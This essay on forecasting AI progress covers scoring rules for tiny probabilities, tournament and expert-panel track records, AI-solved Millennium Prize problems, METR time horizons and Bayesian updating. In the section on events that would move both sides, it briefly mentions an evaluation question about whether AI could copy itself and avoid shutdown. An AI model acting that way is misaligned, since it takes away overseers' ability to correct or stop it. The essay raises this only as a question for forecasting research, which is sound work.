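A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (some versions double the score). The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is better under both rules, and a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should state the probability she believes.

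| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same penalty whatever happens. If such events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% raises her average penalty by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, per question. Saying 50.9% instead of 50% for a fair coin raises it by the same amount. In a Brier ranking, ordinary disagreements about questions near 50% therefore outweigh a tenfold error in a small probability.

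The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold error nearly 90 times as much as the error about the coin. It also penalizes overconfidence more, since saying 0.1% when 1% is right loses about twice as many points as saying 1% when 0.1% is right. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 0.1% gains 0.009 points on a rival who says 1%. When it does happen, she loses 2.3 points to the rival, so she needs about 250 questions without an event to make up for one with an event. A forecaster who says 0% can never recover if the event happens, because the penalty is infinite.

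### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a forecaster has given tiny probabilities to *n* independent events, and none of them has happened. If each had probability *p*, the chance that none would happen is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual statistical convention, the record supports a rate below *p* once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* questions. If one of the events does happen, the number of questions needed rises by more than half.

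| Claim about the true rate | Questions needed with no events | Questions needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

A sceptic who makes twenty such forecasts a year would need 15 years in which none of the events happened to support "below 1%", and 150 such years to support "below 0.1%". Even if her events really happen 0.1% of the time, she has only a 5% chance of getting through those 3,000 questions without one happening.

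It is easier to check whether someone who says 0.1% should have been saying 1%. If they say 0.1% for 300 events and that figure is right, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens. If the right figure is 1%, that chance is 5%. Seeing none of them happen would therefore be good evidence against 1%, but it would be little help in deciding between 0.1% and 0.3%.

These numbers all assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are about as informative about the average rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 300 questions are about as informative as 19 independent ones. A sceptic could therefore make many correct forecasts about what AI won't do by 2027 and show little more than that progress was slow for two years.

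### Calibration near zero in other fields

Most of the evidence comes from geopolitics, where moving pooled forecasts further from 50%, a correction called extremizing, made them more accurate, so they had been too close to 50%. Random error is one likely reason. Han and Budescu describe another, proposed by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, which is that forecasters move towards 50% when they suspect they lack information. This is sensible for each forecaster, but it leaves the average of many such forecasts too close to 50%.

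That helps the sceptics less than it seems to. It suggests that events with a pooled forecast of 2% happened less than 2% of the time, but analysts usually choose the size of the correction by its effect on the Brier score, as Han and Budescu do, and that score differs very little between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. The correction therefore mostly reflects questions with forecasts nearer the middle of the range.

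Forecasters also differ in the direction of correction they need. Han and Budescu fitted the correction to two experts' inflation forecasts from the same European Central Bank survey in 2001. One forecast did best when made less extreme, with a γ of 0.62, and the other when made much more extreme, with a γ of 3.91. Each result depends on a single outcome, so it is little evidence of either expert's habits, but together they show how much the ideal correction can vary.

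In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman reported that forecasters can tell 5% from 2%. The same account describes a test in which researchers rounded tournament forecasts to the broad categories that US intelligence agencies use, such as "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. Rounding made the forecasts significantly less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But the categories were too wide for the test to show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%.

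Forecasting websites have thousands of resolved questions, and Metaculus publishes a chart of how often events happened at each level of probability. But even a large site has limited evidence about forecasts near zero. If seven of 500 events forecast at about 1% happened, the observed rate would be 1.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%. Metaculus also doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, so it can't have a record for forecasts of 0.01%. And many of the lowest forecasts on such sites are made shortly before a deadline, when the outcome is nearly settled, which makes them much easier to get right than forecasts about a technology seven years away.

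### What the 2022 tournament expected of AI

The XPT put low forecasts about AI to a real test. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI's results on well-known tests, and both groups of forecasters had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
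|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result, from July 2025, earns the superforecasters a logarithmic penalty of 3.8 and the experts one of 2.5.

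How bad these four misses are depends on how independent the outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for all four together, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' view by a factor of 65. But all four results came from rapid progress in the same kind of model. In the extreme case, AI would always do well on the other three tests if it won Olympiad gold. The probability of all four results would then equal the probability of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor would fall to less than four. The true factor is probably somewhere in between, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts in either case.

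The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on the tournament's climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so part of their advantage on AI may have come from optimism about their own subjects rather than better judgment about technology.

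Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP supplied a second test when it asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

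AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than a year after the survey closed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution by an internal system, with a version that a computer could check. The problem asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and mathematicians had been stuck on it for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the equations can break down, but noted some controversy around the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. On the same day, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger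 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

In the survey, optimists often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that AI was very far from producing anything serious about any of them. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one, but his date was only about two months too early.

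It is less clear whether LEAP's question will count as a "yes". The rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Without credible reports, the answer is "no". The rules mention no waiting period.

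For the prize itself, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Many of the panelists with low forecasts assumed that LEAP's question had the same conditions, which would make a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible however good AI became.

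Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, read it that way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was pleased to find the two-year rule because it let him forecast almost zero for 2027, which would eventually improve his Brier score. His 2% reflected that rule rather than his view of AI progress. He was twice as optimistic as the median expert for 2030, which his 2027 figure doesn't show.

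The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. It also says that people do not yet understand the proof, and defends the institute's unhurried evaluation of solutions. A reader could take this as the credible report that LEAP's rules require, or could wait for the institute to call the problem solved. The condition about substantial help looks easier to meet, since Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

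If the question resolves "yes", a forecast of 10% gets a Brier penalty of 0.81 and a logarithmic penalty of 2.3, while Mayland's 2% gets 0.96 and 3.9. If it resolves "no" because the institute is slow to act, the 2% will score better than the 10%. Low forecasts from people who thought AI couldn't do this kind of mathematics will also score better, but that would not be evidence that they had judged AI correctly.

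Forecasts on Metaculus show that a low estimate can be correct for its period but a poor guide to the following year. In January 2025, the 75 participants in Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% probability of a solution before July 2025. No solution came in time, so they scored well, but one came 14 months after the deadline. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In August 2025, its 18 participants gave a median date of August 2035 and a 27% chance that it would happen before 2030.

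The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many participants rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026.

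He also reproduces an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The logarithmic penalty for the 0.05% forecast is 7.6. The largest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters can make the same mistake, since people are more likely to write a question about an event when something has made it seem possible.

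### A forecast for one year

Some people did anticipate recent progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
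| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with two nearly exact, two too low and one too high. Although the forecasters were enthusiasts, they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. They overestimated how much the public would worry.

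Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier penalty for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

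People who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone who shares Bouchard's doubts about benchmarks can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for AGI.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters who expected too much of AI have a longer record of failure. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, and it took even longer for computers to discover and prove important theorems. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". More than forty years after that deadline, they still can't.

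Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind, but radiologists also consult other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis.

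Forecasts for driverless cars have been too optimistic many times, as the list by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders shows, and may be again. LEAP told its panelists that driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, based on some 36,000 Waymo rides a day out of 13.6 million rides. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland assumed the share would double every year and got 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

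If the total market hasn't changed, Waymo's half a million rides a week are still a little over 0.5% of trips. Waymo would need about fourteen times as many rides to reach the experts' figure by itself, and about four times as many to reach Mayland's. Other companies' cars count too, and the year in question hasn't started, but the experts' forecast looks much too high. Many of these experts also gave low probabilities to the mathematics. Mayland suspected they had assumed that better AI would quickly put more driverless cars on the road, and had thought too little about regulators and factories.

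In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That autumn he said that the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Critics pointed out that his original statement hadn't been limited to those companies, and programmers elsewhere were still writing much more than a tenth of their code. The prediction was wrong about software as a whole but close for the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. The exact share at those companies depends on whether one counts the many short scripts that AI writes and people use once and throw away.

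Simon and Hinton gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored properly. But scoring rules apply equally to optimists and sceptics. If Simon was 99.9% sure of his date, his logarithmic penalty is 6.9, the same as that of a sceptic who gives a 0.1% chance to something that then happens.

Sceptics made their worst errors on exams, contests and proofs, where a clear standard decides whether an answer is right, while optimists made theirs on whole occupations and on machines that have to work among people. Revenue is an exception, because even the optimists underestimated it. Most definitions of AGI require both kinds of ability, so a sceptic who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right about AGI. But she would need a reason to expect the gap between tests and jobs to last.

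### What the record can settle

When an event given a 10% probability happens, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since about one in ten such events should happen. The Millennium result favours someone who had said 50% over the median expert, who had said 10%, by a factor of five, and it favours the median expert over anyone who had said 0.1% by a factor of 100. It isn't fully independent of the Olympiad gold as evidence, since the same progress in mathematical reasoning probably led to both.

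In the XPT, the people who did best on short-term questions did not agree about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, and found correlations close to zero. Those estimates were about catastrophes, not the date of AGI, but Epoch AI's comparison of people with early and late dates for HLMI had a similar result. Neither result shows that skill doesn't matter, because with 38 questions in one case and about ten in the other, the comparisons could easily have missed a modest link.

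Individually, the tournament's participants also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, the assumption of no change is hard to beat until the year something does change. Extending a trend allows for steady improvement, but it requires a quantity that people have measured for years, and there is no scale on which a known score corresponds to AGI.

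## How a low estimate should move with new evidence

No test score marks the arrival of AGI, so a forecaster has to judge how much more likely each new result is if AGI is near than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by that number, called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a result is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 as if it doesn't. A forecaster at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. A forecaster at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 10 to 19, or about 34%.

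The two forecasters have learned the same thing, yet they now look further apart because the gap between their probabilities has grown from 5 to 33 percentage points. Their odds still differ by the same factor, about 53.

They may also disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks proofs and ordinary jobs depend on the same general ability might have given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 20% chance if AGI is near and 2% if it isn't, a ratio of ten. Someone who thinks a proof mostly takes many attempts and a computer to check them might have said 20% and 15%, a ratio of 1.3, which raises an estimate of 0.1% only to 0.13%. Both reason correctly from what they believed. But anyone can adopt the second view after the proof comes out, so the two probabilities are much more useful if the forecaster wrote them down beforehand.

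The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving 0% or 100% to anything that isn't a matter of logic, because no evidence can move a probability of exactly zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. An estimate can follow this rule and still be too low to respond to evidence in time. A forecaster who starts at one in a billion would need nine independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if AGI is coming soon than if it isn't, to reach even odds, and AGI would probably arrive before she had seen them all.

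### A year without AGI

An estimate should also change as time passes without AGI, because less time remains before its deadline. Mara, the invented forecaster who gives every year the same chance, put AGI by the end of 2031 at 16%. If 2027 passes without it, her estimate falls to 13%. Jonas, who thinks AGI requires four breakthroughs, stays at 1.4% because he had given 2027 almost no chance.

The probability for "the next ten years" behaves differently, because its deadline moves:

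| Ten years from the end of | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29% | 12% |
| 2027 | 29% | 15% |
| 2031 | 29% | 29% |
| 2036 | 29% | 44% |

Jonas's figure more than doubles in five years without any good news, only because the window slides into the years when he expects AGI. (The table assumes he can't tell whether a breakthrough has happened. If he could see at the end of 2031 that none had, he would be back at 12%, and if he had seen exactly one, he would say 28%.)

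"Not in the next ten years" is a new claim each time someone makes it. If a sceptic repeated "1% in the next ten years" forever, AGI would take about 690 years to become more likely than not. If she expects it this century, she has to raise her estimate at some point, and it's fair to ask what evidence would make her do so. Bouchard's deadline has moved from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2036, while her upper limit on the probability has dropped from 0.1% to 0.01%. The extra years alone could only have raised her estimate, so if her first estimate was near 0.1%, she must have seen evidence that strongly favours a long wait.

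### What the same people said later

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The panelists answered on a scale by Nate Silver on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups. Of all 264, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. One level is the distance from electricity to agriculture, so people could change their minds quite a lot and still count among the 74%. The question also left out AGI, so the answers can't show whether anyone changed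 their date for it.

Forecasters who publish dates moved their estimates further, and in both directions. In 2025 most moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Much of the evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments that models would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but they did not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but it had not made the jump he had considered possible.

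In 2026 the revisions went the other way. The AI Futures Project published its reasons each time:

| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Around New Year | AI replaces programmers at an AI company: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | First version of the current model |
| 2 April | The same: mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
| 16 August | Slightly earlier | New estimates from programmers' productivity and company revenue |
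| 10 November | AI replaces all researchers at an AI company: probably 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research |

Part of the April change came from judgment rather than measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thinks an automated programmer needs from three years to one. He now estimates that models' horizons double every four months, so this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

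The August forecast used a measure closer to the milestone. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. Growing from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. The three also agreed to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as the technology allows. Only some of them had assumed this before, so a small part of any difference from their earlier dates may come from the change in the question.

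November's revision was the largest. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

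They then applied Bayes' rule by computer, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median remaining future, an AI able to replace all human researchers arrived in February 2027. The method is sound, but it relies on the few simulations in the model's extreme tail, where small mistakes in the assumptions matter most. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, made the date later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The speed-up estimate is also shaky, because at the low end of METR's range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which wouldn't have surprised anyone much.

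Other measures had been behind the schedule of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The November speed-up, if correct, is five months ahead of the scenario.

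Two days later, Davidson took a similar view but treated two claims separately. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he updates strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. The METR report can therefore justify different ratios for different claims, so a forecaster has to say which claim she is revising.

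### The METR measure as a test

LEAP's forecast of time horizons can illustrate this. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Counted in doublings, the rise from 1.5 hours was almost 90% of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

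The measure then began to fail. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing this assessment, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

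Faisal gives no success rate, so comparing this with the panel's forecasts, which are for 80% success, takes some guesswork. If a 40-hour week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon might be about 7 hours. That assumes the same ratio as for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko. Extending May's figure at one doubling every 3.6 months gives nearly 11 hours instead. Either would be at least twice what the panel expected for the end of 2026. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028.

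(When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdko called its 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours by the end of that year. That was right about 2025, but models came close to four hours only about four months after the scenario's date.)

None of these figures is precise. METR (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, so the difference between 3.1 and 3.5 hours is meaningless. The growth rate is more certain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The difficulty of multiplying a horizon by a given amount also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On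 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. The growth since GPT-5's 25 minutes is therefore more impressive than an equal multiple from 3 minutes would have been.

A new result can raise a forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 by a factor of at most 1 divided by the chance they had given that result. The median expert gave 3.4 hours or more an even chance, so reaching 3.4 hours can at most double her estimate, from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Her estimate would double only if she had thought AGI by then was impossible without that result.

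Seven hours would be a bigger surprise. Suppose a forecaster had given it a 30% chance if AGI comes by 2031 and 10% if it doesn't. Seeing it would then triple the odds of AGI by 2031, raising an estimate of 1% to 2.9% and an estimate of 20% to 43%.

A sceptic can argue for a much lower ratio, partly for reasons METR gives. Its tasks are self-contained, a computer grades them, and the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Scores on tests of this kind may rise quickly whether or not AGI is near. This may be why people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late did about equally well in the AI Digest survey.

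Other evidence favours a later arrival. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. If failures like these are certain when AGI is far off and 70% likely when it is near, their likelihood ratio is 0.7. Multiplying this by the ratio of three for the horizon gives 2.1, which moves the starting estimates of 1% and 20% to about 2% and 34%.

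The size of the gap between tests and real work is still unclear. Using data from inside the companies, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three. But its author had expected horizons on easy-to-check tasks to be about 4 times METR's, and now thinks the factor is around 20. A forecaster who believes Naam should hardly change their estimate after a new METR result, while one who believes the smaller factor should give it more weight.

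### Do predictable revisions show poor calibration?

A forecaster who expects her probability to rise should raise it now, because her current figure has to equal the average of the figures she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of arguments between sceptics and worried experts, gives the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and considers an event that has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate will rise to 3.37% if the event happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. The weighted average of those two figures is 1%, even though her estimate has an 80% chance of falling.

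Low estimates therefore tend to drift downwards, with rare large jumps up, so Bouchard's falling figures don't by themselves indicate poor calibration. Dates also drift. As long as AGI doesn't arrive and nothing else changes, Mara's median moves a year later every year, and this may explain some of the lengthening in 2025. The 2026 revisions moved dates earlier, against that drift, so they required new evidence or a change of mind. Three revisions in the same direction from the AI Futures Project aren't suspicious, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

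Repeated errors on one kind of question are more worrying, and someone who keeps guessing too low should start guessing higher before the next result comes in. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later METR already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that she had been much too conservative.

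The size of revisions offers another check. If a forecaster starts at *p* and revises correctly until the outcome is known, the squares of all the changes add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.001 for a starting estimate of 0.1%. A single move from 0.1% to 5% adds 0.0024, more than twice that expected total. One careful sceptic can make such a move through bad luck, but if most people who had said 0.1% made it, their original figures were too low.

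### Events that would move both sides

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned experts' had fallen from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert. They expected questions about near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities to close less.

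That result doesn't carry over directly to AGI dates. Both groups gave powerful AI a chance of about 90% by 2100, so news of better AI could do little to resolve their disagreement. A sceptic about AGI itself disagrees with others about what AI will be able to do, so the same news is directly relevant.

Sceptics and people who expect AGI soon are most likely to agree on evidence from ordinary work. Bouchard trusts evidence from real jobs over benchmarks, and people who expect AGI soon think AI will soon do those jobs. If models started to meet employers' usual standards on messy tasks at many organisations, and learned a new role from a few corrections, sceptics would lose their main argument. If test scores kept climbing for years while results like Hong's stayed the same, people who expect AGI soon should move their estimates later.

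Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. We can compare a 50% estimate from that range with a sceptic's 0.1%. If 2027 ends without such AI or such a slowdown, the sceptic will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Lifland and colleagues did, whereas if the AI does arrive, they will have given it 500 times the sceptic's probability.

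Forecasters can write down in advance how such events would change their estimates. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is 0.1%, and she says she would raise it to 20% if a model met Hong's standard by the end of 2027. To be consistent, she can give that event a chance of at most 0.5%. If she thinks its chance is 10%, she has to raise her estimate now or accept that the event would raise it to 1% at most.
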